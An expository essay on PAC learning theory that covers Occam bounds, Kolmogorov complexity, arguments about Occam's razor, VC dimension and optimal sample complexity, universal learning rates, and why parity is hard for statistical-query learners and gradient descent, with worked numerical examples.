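The target agrees with the sample, so the learner never outputs a function whose description is longer than L bits. There are at most 2ᴸ descriptions of that length or less: each is the beginning of at least one string of exactly L bits, and no two of them begin the same string. A function with an error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that any of the bad functions survives is therefore at most 2ᴸ·e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

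m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With ε = δ = 0.05, a target with a 20-bit description needs at most 338 examples, and one with a 200-bit description needs at most 2,833. Each extra bit raises this upper bound by about 14 examples.

This is a good reply to the argument because the same learner handles every target that the language can describe, under every distribution, and nobody designed it around a particular target. The number of examples it needs can differ from target to target, so this is a case of nonuniform learnability.

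The bound is only an upper bound, however, so a long description doesn't prove that a target is hard. A cut-off between 0 and 1 may take 200 bits to write down, but a learner that uses the largest positive example as its cut-off needs at most 59 examples at ε = δ = 0.05, whatever the digits of the target cut-off are.

The choice of language is a more serious problem. A new language can describe the 200-bit target with the single bit 0 and every other function with its old description preceded by a 1. The bound for the 200-bit target then falls from 2,833 to 74, while the bound for the 20-bit target, which now has a 21-bit description, rises from 338 to 352. This reverses their ranking, although the derivation is equally valid in both languages.

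We have to choose the language before seeing the sample. Otherwise we could memorise the sample, give the memorised table a one-bit description, and claim that 74 examples guarantee its accuracy. The derivation fails in that case because the list of candidates depends on the data.

Description length is one kind of prior. Suppose each function has a weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and the learner outputs the heaviest function that fits the data. If the target has weight w, at most 1/w functions can have weight w or more, so ln(1/w) replaces L ln 2 in the bound. A description of L bits corresponds to a weight of 2^(−L), so choosing a description language amounts to choosing a prior.

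The shortest consistent description can also be very hard to find. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain that Blumer and colleagues introduced Occam algorithms in 1987 because this search is NP-hard for some classes. An Occam algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its output may be longer than the target's description, up to Lᶜ·m^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. Because α is below 1, the description grows more slowly than the sample, so the bound still works with enough data. But allowing longer descriptions can greatly increase the number of examples the bound requires. For a 20-bit target with c = 1 and α = 1/2, the same derivation gives about 77,000 examples instead of 338.

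### Kolmogorov complexity

The one-bit language looks like a trick, and one might try to exclude it by allowing only universal languages, which can express any computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it in such a language. For any two universal languages, these lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for all functions, because each language can run the other's programs through a translator of fixed length.

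The constant depends on the two languages and can be large. If the original language in the example above is universal, so is the modified one, and their constant is at least 199 bits, because the favoured target's description shrank from 200 bits to 1. A translator of 1,000 bits can shift the Occam bound by 13,863 examples at ε = 0.05. Two targets have the same order of simplicity in both languages if their description lengths in one language differ by more than twice the constant. But the constant has no upper limit across all universal languages, and for any two targets we can build a universal language that makes whichever one we choose the simpler.

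Most functions are complex in every language, although the language determines which ones are exceptions. There are 2^1,048,576 functions on 20-bit strings but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description shorter than 1,048,566 bits. The constant matters less as the complexity of a family of targets grows without limit, so Kolmogorov complexity can compare growth rates even though it can't rank two individual functions.

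No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so the ideal shortest-program learner can't be implemented. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite a dilemma that Sven Neth raised in 2023 about a closely related method of prediction. We need a computable approximation to make actual predictions, but the usual answer to the problem of language choice applies only to the uncomputable ideal version.

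### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Blumer and colleagues published their 1987 theorem under the title *Occam's Razor*, and textbooks have often presented it as support for the principle. If a learner finds a 20-bit rule that fits 338 examples, the rule is probably accurate, but if it has to search among 200-bit rules to find one that fits, 338 examples don't give the same assurance, because one of so many rules might fit by luck.

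Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, replies that the proof uses only the number of candidate hypotheses. He proves a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which chooses from an equally small set of the most complex hypotheses. By the same reasoning, this theorem would justify preferring complexity. Herrmann argues that a restricted set of hypotheses makes learning possible, provided the set is guaranteed to contain one close to the truth.

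Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, had made a similar point with a deliberately odd example. He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is p^(p^p) for a prime p no larger than the sample size. With 100 examples, there are 25 such rules. The number of the third already has 2,185 digits, so most of them have extremely long descriptions. Even so, the chance that any of them fits all 100 examples despite an error rate of 10 per cent or more is at most 25 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent.

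Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that a small set is useless if it leaves out the target. A learner that starts with the shortest descriptions and works upwards will eventually reach the target without knowing anything about it in advance. It can't start with the longest, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. Giving each function on 10-bit strings a single description would remove this obstacle, but if we knew only that the target's description had at least 20 bits, the learner would still have to consider almost all 2^1,024 functions. The bound would then be about 14,000 examples, although there are only 1,024 possible inputs.

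This is a good objection to the Anti-Occam algorithm, but it doesn't show that simple rules are more likely to be true. The same derivation works for any ordered list of functions. If the learner outputs the first function that fits, and the target is in position k, the bound is (ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. A target in position one million needs at most 337, whether the list runs from simple to complex or is in random order. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept the philosophical conclusion. They see Occam algorithms as a practical way to organise a search, and note that another parameter with a natural lowest value could replace description length. In a later comment on the exchange, Shalizi defends Herrmann's algorithms as well defined. They depend on the choice of representation, but so do the original Occam algorithms.

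Herrmann also argued that a result in the other direction, from learnability to the existence of an Occam algorithm, would be more interesting. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial version in 1990, for classes where changing a function's labels on finitely many inputs always gives another function in the class. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, extended it to Occam algorithms whose output length doesn't depend on δ. This connects learning and compression more closely, but an Occam algorithm may still need more data than some other learner for the same class.

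A different defence of the razor applies simplicity to classes of rules rather than single rules. In *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix*, Harman and Kulkarni (2003) argue that in some problems, a simpler rule that fits the data fairly well is likely to make fewer errors on new cases than a complex rule that fits better. They suggest measuring simplicity by VC dimension instead of the number of parameters. The two measures can differ widely. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but as a class they can fit any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so their VC dimension is infinite. In their later book, Harman and Kulkarni are reluctant to call what VC dimension measures "simplicity".

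*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one on polynomials, gives a conditional argument for simplicity. A learner can have a PAC guarantee only if its class has finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Someone who wants such a guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a class with low VC dimension, which the paper still calls simple. Unlike description length, VC dimension doesn't depend on how we write the functions down. But the guarantee is only that the result will be close to the best function in the class, and that function may be poor.

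The philosopher John Norton would object that this makes the argument circular, because he thinks a preference for simplicity works only where the facts of a particular field happen to suit it. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper replies with an argument about what the learner stands to gain or lose. For example, given 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, one learner might penalise the richer classes while another treats them all alike. At δ = 0.05, the penalty reduces the error allowance in the guarantee by about 44 per cent if the best function is already in the 25th class, and increases it by about 2 per cent if the best function appears only in the 100th. The penalty is therefore a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe that the truth is simple.

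Sterkenburg's reply is convincing as advice about choosing a learner, if we fix the order of the classes before seeing the data. It doesn't show that individual targets are simple or complex in themselves, because a target's penalty depends on the class we put it in.

Many targets may still rank similarly in difficulty across learners used in practice. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite evidence that deep neural networks favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. These networks learn simple Boolean functions well but do poorly on complex ones, which are the great majority. Real datasets tend to be highly structured, so this bias often suits them. Two networks may therefore both learn the first-bit function more easily than the table of coin tosses, even though the table is easier for the learner that always outputs it.

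## Comparing hypothesis classes

Most results in PAC learning rank classes of functions, not single targets. They use the class sample complexity, which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines as the number of examples the best learner needs for the worst target in the class under the worst distribution. It is infinite if no finite number of examples is enough.

A class of one function needs no examples, and a class containing only a function and its exact opposite needs one. Any other pair of functions needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε examples, because the two may disagree only in a region with probability just above ε, and the learner can't tell them apart until it gets an example from that region.

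For larger classes, the exact sample complexity is usually unknown. Theorists prove an upper bound by showing that a particular learner succeeds, and a lower bound by showing that every learner fails on some target and distribution.

### The bound for finite classes

Suppose the class H is finite and contains the target. A consistent learner outputs a member of H that agrees with every training label. A function is bad if its error is above ε. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in lecture notes for *COS 511*, explain the intuition for the bound, which is that a bad function makes mistakes so often that a few hundred examples will probably expose one and rule out the function.

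The derivation is the same as for the Occam bound, with |H| in place of 2ᴸ. Adding up the survival probabilities of all the bad functions, a step called the union bound, gives at most |H|·e^(−εm), and this is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For ten true-or-false variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 140 examples for conjunctions and about 7,130 for all Boolean functions. A conjunction is a rule such as "x₁ AND NOT x₄". Course slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison count the conjunctions by noting that each variable can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules and a bound of (10.99 + 3.00)/0.1. The class of all Boolean functions has 2^1,024 members, because there are 1,024 possible inputs and two choices of label for each.

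Each new variable adds about 11 examples to the bound for conjunctions but roughly doubles the bound for all functions. With 20 variables, the bound is 250 examples for conjunctions and about 7.3 million for all functions.

The bound of 7,130 examples is seven times the number of possible inputs. A learner can need more examples than there are inputs because random draws repeat. If all 1,024 inputs are equally likely, it takes about 2,500 draws to be 95 per cent sure of having seen nine-tenths of them. The worst distributions have one very common input and 1,023 rare ones. On these, a consistent learner that is wrong on every unseen input needs roughly 4,000 examples, while one that guesses at random on unseen inputs needs only about 2,100. The bound is well above what even a very bad consistent learner needs because the union bound adds up the survival probabilities of 2^1,024 functions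 as if no two ever survived together, although many differ on only a few inputs.

Two upper bounds therefore don't prove that one class is harder than another, because the larger bound may just be looser. A proof needs a lower bound for the harder class. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, at these values of ε and δ, no learner can learn the class of all Boolean functions on ten variables from 511 or fewer examples. Conjunctions need at most 140, so they are the easier class.

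### Shattering and VC dimension

The class of cut-offs between 0 and 1 is infinite, so ln|H| is infinite too, yet 106 examples are enough for any consistent learner at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The class is less rich than its size suggests. On m different inputs, cut-offs can produce only m + 1 labellings, because each labelling is positive up to some point and negative after it.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove a bound that counts labellings instead of functions. If H[2m] is the largest number of ways in which the class can label 2m inputs, a consistent learner succeeds when

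m ≥ (2/ε)·log₂(2·H[2m]/δ) and m ≥ 8/ε.

For cut-offs, H[2m] is 2m + 1, and the smallest m that satisfies both conditions at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 is 726. This is about seven times the figure from the direct argument, but the general method also works for many classes that have no direct argument. It fails only if the number of labellings keeps doubling with every additional input, because the right-hand side then grows faster than m and no sample size satisfies the inequality.

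The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is where this doubling stops. A class shatters a set of k inputs if its members produce all 2ᵏ possible labellings of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

- Cut-offs have d = 1. With two inputs, no cut-off makes the smaller one negative and the larger one positive.
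- Intervals on a line, positive inside and negative outside, have d = 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one or neither. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.
- Half-planes, which are positive on one side of a straight line, have d = 3. A line can separate any selection of a triangle's corners from the rest. With four points, either one of them lies within the triangle or line segment formed by others, and no line can cut it off alone, or the four form a quadrilateral, and no line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other.

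Proving that a class has VC dimension d = 3 requires finding one set of three points that it shatters and showing that it shatters no set of four. The maximum number of ways a class can label m points doubles with each added point until m reaches d, then grows much more slowly, at most on the order of mᵈ. For example, intervals can label 100 points on a line in 5,051 of about 10³⁰ possible ways.

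### The best possible rate

A lower bound follows from shattering. Suppose the class shatters d inputs, one of which has probability 1 − 8ε while the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Because the class can produce every labelling of these inputs, the labels in the sample don't help predict the labels of unseen inputs, just as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Only about 8εm of the m examples come from the rare inputs. If that is less than half of d − 1, at least half of the rare inputs are unseen. These have a total probability of at least 4ε, and the learner mislabels half of them on average, so its error is about 2ε. The number of examples needed therefore grows at least in proportion to d/ε.

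Hanneke gives the exact lower bounds from earlier work. For any class with at least three functions, every learner needs at least

((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ)

examples if ε is below 1/2, and at least (d − 1)/(32ε) if ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. For the conjunctions above, the first formula gives 27 examples, so their class sample complexity is somewhere between 27 and 140.

For decades, the best general upper bounds contained an additional logarithm. Hanneke's paper removed it and so established the growth rate of the class sample complexity in the realizable case, where the class contains the target:

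Θ((d + log(1/δ))/ε).

In the agnostic case, the learner has to come within ε of the best function in the class, which may itself make mistakes. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the optimal rate as

Θ((d + log(1/δ))/ε²)

and notes that a learner achieves it by minimising training error. A coin explains the ε². Suppose every input is the same and its label is positive with a probability of either 51 or 49 per cent. To choose the better constant prediction, the learner has to tell which. In m tosses, the share of positive labels typically varies by about 0.5/√m, and this falls to 1 percentage point only at 2,500 tosses. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tosses. In the realizable case a single mistake rules a function out for good, but here the learner has to compare error rates.

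### Consistent learners on the same class

The optimal rate describes the sample complexity of the best learner for a class. Learners for the same class can have very different sample complexities, even if they all fit the training labels perfectly. The classical upper bound for these consistent learners is O((d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε), and for some of them the log(1/ε) factor is unavoidable.

*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual example. The class consists of all functions that are positive on at most d inputs, and the target is negative everywhere. The learner returns a function with as many positive inputs as the sample allows. Suppose there are 999 equally likely inputs, with d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If ten or more inputs are missing from the sample, the learner labels ten of them positive, and its error is 10/999, just above ε. To succeed,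 it must see at least 990 of the 999 inputs, which takes about 5,200 examples to achieve with probability 1 − δ.

The logarithm comes from the coupon collector problem, in which a collector who needs a complete set of cards keeps drawing duplicates towards the end. A more cautious learner avoids this problem by labelling an input positive only if that input appeared with a positive label in the sample. This learner is also consistent, and fewer than 1,000 examples are enough for it to learn every target in the class under every distribution.

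Choosing a better consistent learner doesn't always help, though. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, notes that for some classes every proper learner (one that always outputs a member of the class) needs the extra factor. An optimal learner for such a class must sometimes output a function outside the class, even though the target is inside it. A majority vote is one way to do this, since a majority vote of intervals, for example, need not be an interval.

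Hanneke's learner takes a vote among many consistent classifiers. It splits the sample into four quarters and makes three recursive calls. Each call subdivides the first quarter further and keeps a different pair of the other three quarters as training data. Each group of voters therefore leaves out one quarter that the other two groups train on. Where one group tends to be wrong, the other groups' training data probably includes correctly labelled examples, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The disadvantage is the number of classifiers the method must train, which is about m^0.79 for a sample of m examples, or 59,049 for a sample of 1,048,576.

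Larsen proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws random subsamples from the training data with replacement, trains a consistent classifier on each and takes a majority vote. He showed that 18·ln(2m/δ) subsamples are enough, which is 316 for the same sample of 1,048,576 examples and δ = 0.05.

### The vote of three

In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) reduced the number of voters to three. Their method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains the same consistent learner on each block, and labels every new input by majority vote. A smaller vote would not work, because two voters can tie.

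The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three classifiers are wrong there. Let p be the probability, over random blocks, that a classifier gets a particular input wrong. The blocks are independent, so two given classifiers are both wrong on that input with probability p². For example, if p is 10 per cent, a given pair are both wrong 1 per cent of the time.

Squaring doesn't help much on inputs where p is close to 1, so the proof has to show that such inputs are rare. Aden-Ali and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that the vote has the optimal average error, sort the inputs into bands, with p between 1/2 and 1 in the first, between 1/4 and 1/2 in the second, and so on. If a band had a large total probability, each block would contain many examples from it. The classical bound for consistent learners would then guarantee a low error within the band, which contradicts the high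 values of p that define it. The total probability of band i is therefore at most of order i·2ⁱ·d/n, where n is the number of examples. Multiplying this by the chance that two classifiers are both wrong, about 4⁻ⁱ, gives i·2⁻ⁱ·d/n. These terms shrink so fast that their sum is of order d/n, without a logarithm. For a single classifier, the chance of error is about 2⁻ⁱ, so the terms don't shrink.

For example, suppose the bad learner for the class with 999 inputs labels the ten lowest-numbered unseen inputs as positive. A single classifier trained on 4,500 examples has an error above 1 per cent in about two-thirds of samples. Three classifiers trained on 1,500 examples each are individually worse, since each almost certainly labels ten inputs wrongly. But their blocks of examples miss different inputs, so their majority vote is wrong on only about five of the 999 inputs on average.

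A low average error doesn't rule out an occasional large error. To bound that risk, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy apply Markov's inequality to a high power of the error, since applying it to the average error would bring back a factor of 1/δ. Let V be the probability of the region where two particular classifiers are both wrong. The average of V^q is the chance that q new inputs all fall in this region. Because the blocks are independent, this chance again becomes an average of squares, and the proof adds the q inputs one at a time, bounding each conditional probability. The q-th root of the average of V^q is therefore at most a constant times (d + q)/n. By Markov's inequality, V exceeds e times that value with probability at most e^(−q). If q is ln(1/δ), rounded up, this probability is at most δ, so the bound depends on δ only through its logarithm.

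The three voting classifiers must train on separate blocks. In 2015 Hans Simon proposed training one classifier on the first block, one on the first two and one on all three, so that each has at least as much data as in the three-way split. But Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that when the training sets overlap in this way, a badly chosen consistent learner can repeat its mistakes, which leaves an extra factor of log log(n/d) in the worst case.

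### Growth rates and usable numbers

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most

10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 13 billion examples. Some of that comes from rounding up at the end of the proof, but the unrounded constants still give about 2 billion.

The same paper states an explicit version of the classical bound, which applies to every consistent learner and gives about 59,000 examples. This older bound grows faster as ε shrinks, but here it is about 200,000 times smaller than the new one. At d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below roughly 10^(−700,000).

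The classical bound even gives a better guarantee for the vote than the 2026 theorem does. The vote's error is at most one and a half times that of the worst voter, because every mistake requires at least two wrong votes. If each of the three classifiers has an error of at most 2ε/3, the vote's error is therefore at most ε, and the classical bound guarantees this with fewer than 300,000 examples in total. The 2026 theorem establishes how the vote's sample complexity grows, but its constant is unsuitable for deciding how much data to collect.

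Another optimal learner has a much better constant, 9.64, which gives about 13,200 examples. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) build it in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* by combining one-inclusion graph predictors trained on longer and longer initial parts of the sample. When functions that fit the sample disagree about a new input, such a predictor follows a rule fixed in advance. With this rule, if each input in a set is held out in turn as the new one, the predictor is wrong on at most d of them.

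| For d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Necessary for every learner | 297 |
| Sufficient for the one-inclusion vote | 13,200 |
| Sufficient for any consistent learner | 59,000 |
| Sufficient for the vote of three, by the 2026 theorem | 13,000,000,000 |

Even with the best of these results, the number of examples known to be sufficient is 44 times the number known to be necessary. If two classes have VC dimensions of 10 and 20, the optimal rate alone isn't enough to prove that the second needs more examples at these values of ε and δ. It is enough to prove that a class of dimension 10,000 needs more than one of dimension 10, provided δ is small enough for the lower bound that contains d to apply.

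### More than two labels, and imperfect classes

Several results from 2026 extend these rates. With more than two possible labels, the DS dimension, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz defined in 2014, replaces the VC dimension. Earlier upper bounds grew as the 1.5th power of the DS dimension. Pabbaraju (2026) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* that the growth is linear, so for a class of DS dimension 100 the main term is one tenth as large as in the earlier bounds. The optimal realizable rate now has the same form as for two labels. Zou proved that the agnostic rate also holds for partial classes, whose functions may be undefined on some inputs, such as those too close to a boundary.

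The realizable and agnostic rates are also two ends of one formula. Let L be the error of the best function in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose sample complexity is, up to a constant, the best possible for every value of L. It grows like

(d + log(1/δ))·(L/ε² + 1/ε).

At ε = 0.01, the second bracket is 110 if L is 0.001 and 1,100 if L is 0.1. A class that contains a nearly perfect function therefore needs almost as few examples as one that contains the target, and the ε² matters only when L is larger than ε. The proved constant is again very large, 2 × 10⁸ in the error bound.

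Sample complexity can grow as 1/ε² even when labels contain no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that give each input a fixed label but lie outside the class. Its bounds depend on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If the diameter is finite, a learner can memorise enough labels to bring the growth back to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² growth remains when the diameter is infinite, as with cut-offs on a line, because a target can then label a huge number of rare inputs in a pattern that looks like tosses of a slightly biased coin. The learner hardly ever sees the same input twice, so it can't distinguish this pattern from noise.

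### What a class figure leaves out

The class sample complexity doesn't describe any particular target, because one target, such as the function that copies the first of 20 bits, can belong to many classes with very different sample complexities. Targets within one class can also differ. Consider a simple learner for conjunctions of ten variables, with all 1,024 inputs equally likely. It starts with all 20 possible conditions, each variable and its negation, and deletes every condition that a positive example violates. If the target requires all ten variables to be true, it is positive on only one input. The learner's starting rule is negative everywhere, so its error is about 0.1 per cent before it sees any data, and the sample complexity is 0. If the target is x₁ alone, the learner has to delete 19 extra conditions, NOT x₁ and the 18 on the other nine variables, and any that remains causes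 an error of at least 25 per cent. It needs 20 examples. The longer rule is easier to learn here because it is almost always negative, but the class bound of 140 is the same for both targets.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. The PAC guarantee allows a different worst distribution for each sample size, but in practice the data source stays the same while the sample grows. The guarantee therefore describes only the upper edge of the learning curves for individual distributions.

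A learner's average error can fall exponentially under every fixed distribution while its worst-case error over all distributions falls only like 1/n. One uncertain input is enough to show this. Suppose the input has probability p and a positive label, and the learner labels it negative until it appears in the sample. After n examples the average error is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially for any fixed p. With p = 0.1, it is less than three in a million after 100 examples. But the p that gives the largest error changes with n. It is 1/(n + 1), and the error there is about 1/(e·n). After 100 examples that is 0.0037, more than a thousand times the error with p = 0.1.

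### The three universal rates

Bousquet and colleagues therefore study a weaker guarantee. A class is universally learnable at rate R(n) if one learner has an average error of at most C·R(cn) for every target in the class and every distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the target and the distribution. They prove that every class with at least three functions has one of three optimal rates.

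| Optimal rate | Example of a class |
|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−n) | Cut-offs at whole numbers |
| Linear, 1/n | Cut-offs anywhere on a line |
| Arbitrarily slow | All (measurable) functions on an interval |

Cut-offs on the whole numbers and on a continuous line both have VC dimension 1, so the PAC rate is the same for both. For a fixed target, however, the error can fall at different rates. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the target is positive up to 50. A learner that uses the largest positive example as its cut-off makes no more mistakes once it has seen the largest positive input that has nonzero probability. That input's probability is fixed, so the chance that it hasn't appeared falls exponentially with the sample size n. On a continuous line there is always another possible input closer to the true cut-off, so the gap between the learner's cut-off and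 the true one shrinks roughly like 1/n without reaching zero.

Two kinds of infinite tree determine which rate applies. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with one branch for each of the two labels, and every finite path from the root must agree with some function in the class. Cut-offs on a line have an infinite Littlestone tree, which starts at 0.5, continues with 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the label, and keeps halving the remaining interval. Whole-number cut-offs don't have one, because a negative label at 50, for example, leaves only finitely many possible cut-offs, so that branch must end. Classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have the exponential rate.

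A VCL tree replaces the single inputs of a Littlestone tree with groups of inputs that grow by one at each level, and has a branch for every labelling of the group. If a class has an infinite VCL tree, its members can produce every labelling of ever larger groups along each path, and learning can be arbitrarily slow. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the linear rate.

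Ranking classes by universal rate can contradict ranking them by VC dimension. Suppose the inputs are divided into disjoint groups of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each function is positive on some members of a single group and negative everywhere else. The class shatters every group, so its VC dimension is infinite and it isn't PAC learnable. Yet its universal rate is exponential, because one positive example identifies the group and leaves only finitely many possible functions. The choice of learner also matters, since some classes with an exponential optimal rate have consistent learners that are arbitrarily slow.

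*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) shows that in the agnostic setting, the error above the best in the class can fall at four rates: exponentially, slightly slower than exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. In the realizable setting, Pabbaraju's result completes the proof that the three rates for two labels also apply to more than two.

Universal rates address the complaint about worst-case distributions, but they don't determine how many examples a learner needs. The constants can be so unfavourable that an exponential curve stays nearly flat for the first million examples. A universal rate is also a property of a class, not of a single target. For example, the cut-off at 0.5 belongs to the class of all cut-offs on the line, which has the linear rate. It also belongs to the class containing only the cut-offs 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which has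 the exponential rate, as does every finite class with at least three functions.

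## Targets that are easy or hard for gradient descent

The sample complexity of a class is defined for the best possible learner, with no limit on computing time. A network trained by gradient descent may need far more examples because gradient descent can't always use the information in a sample. Parity is the standard example of a target that gradient descent can fail to learn even when the sample contains enough information to identify it.

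### Parity

In a parity problem, the inputs are strings of n bits, and the label says whether a hidden subset of k positions contains an odd number of ones. With n = 100 and k = 5, there are 75,287,520 possible subsets. By the finite-class bound, 212 examples are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, whatever the distribution. Fewer are needed if all strings are equally likely, because two different parities then disagree on exactly half of the strings. Each example therefore rules out any given wrong subset with probability 1/2, and after 31 examples there is at least a 95 per cent chance that only the right subset remains.

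A computer can check 75 million subsets one by one, but the number of subsets grows roughly like nᵏ. A faster method treats each example as an equation. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example shows whether the sum of sᵢ over the positions where its string has a one is odd or even. This is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination solves a system of such equations in about n³ steps. With 105 random examples, the solution is unique with probability at least 31/32, even if the learner doesn't know that k is 5.

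Gaussian elimination works only if the labels are correct. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a set of 100 equations is entirely correct only about once in 38,000 attempts. A learner could keep trying new sets, but with 1,000 bits the chance falls to about 2 in 10⁴⁶. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives the best general method known for noisy parities, which takes only slightly less than exponential time. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no fast method exists.

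### Learning from averages

Gradient descent averages a quantity over many examples and moves the weights accordingly, rather than solving equations. For parity, these averages contain almost no information about which bits matter. When all strings are equally likely, the label has zero correlation with each individual bit and with the parity of every wrong subset. If the label is the parity of five bits, a learner that has found four of them and predicts with their parity is right half the time, just like a learner that has found none.

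Learners in Michael Kearns's statistical query model see only averages. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines a query as a function of the input and the label that takes the values +1 and −1. The learner chooses the function and receives its average over D, with an error of up to t, called the tolerance. With real data, the learner can estimate this average from a sample of on the order of 1/t² examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. Kearns wanted a way to design learners that cope with noise, and he proved that any efficient statistical query learner can be adapted to randomly flipped labels.

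Zhao explains why learners that rely on approximate answers to correlation queries fail on parity. Parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. If the tolerance is t, at most 1/t² parities can have a correlation larger than t with the query. For every other parity, the answer "no correlation" is within the tolerance, so a query may rule out no more than 1/t² candidates.

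With 100 bits and an unknown k, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate parities, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the answer to each query is as accurate as an average over a billion examples, a query rules out at most about a billion candidates. The learner therefore needs more than 10²¹ queries, while Gaussian elimination needs 105 examples.

VC dimension doesn't measure this difficulty. The class of parities on n bits has VC dimension n, so it counts as easy in PAC theory, but its statistical query dimension is 2ⁿ. The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest N for which the class contains N functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/N in absolute value. Reyzin shows that decision trees are also hard for statistical queries, because a tree with n nodes can encode a parity of about log n variables.

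Each entry in the gradient over a large batch is an average over the examples, so these limits apply to gradient descent when noise or rounding restricts its precision. They don't apply to every network trained on one example at a time, because specialised architectures can simulate Gaussian elimination.

### Gradient descent on sparse parities

If k is small and known, there are only about nᵏ candidate parities, and gradient descent may be able to learn the right one. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using new examples in every batch. For every combination of configuration, k and n, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20 per cent of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with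 an exponent that increased with k, which is close to the minimum allowed by the statistical query bound. A success rate of 20 per cent is far below the 95 per cent that δ = 0.05 requires, so these results show that the networks can learn parities but don't give the sample complexity of doing so.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the rise does not come from a random search finally succeeding, although it looks that way. The first success of a random search is most likely to come on the first try and less likely to come on each later one, yet none of a million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended much more on the initial weights than on which examples the network saw.

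They attribute this to a weak signal that the gradient contains from the beginning. An example is a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with bits coded as +1 and −1. The unit is active when the sum of the bits is positive. The gradient for weight i depends on how strongly this majority condition correlates with a product of bits. If position i belongs to the hidden subset, the product contains the other k − 1 hidden bits. Otherwise, it contains k + 1 bits, and the correlation is much smaller.

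For k = 4 and n = 101, the average gradient has size 0.0004 for each of the four relevant weights and 0.00001 for each of the others. The gradient from a single example is usually 0, 1 or −1, so it takes at least three million examples for the random variation in the average to shrink to 0.0004. Yet 27 examples contain enough information to identify which four weights are relevant with 95 per cent probability.

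Barak and colleagues proved that this signal lets a two-layer network learn the parity, but their proof makes the restrictive assumptions that k is even, the initial weights have a special form, and each batch has on the order of nᵏ examples. With batches that large, one step is enough to reveal the relevant bits. In the experiments, batches of a single example also worked, which the theorem doesn't explain. For larger n, the number of steps grew faster than the trend at smaller n suggested.

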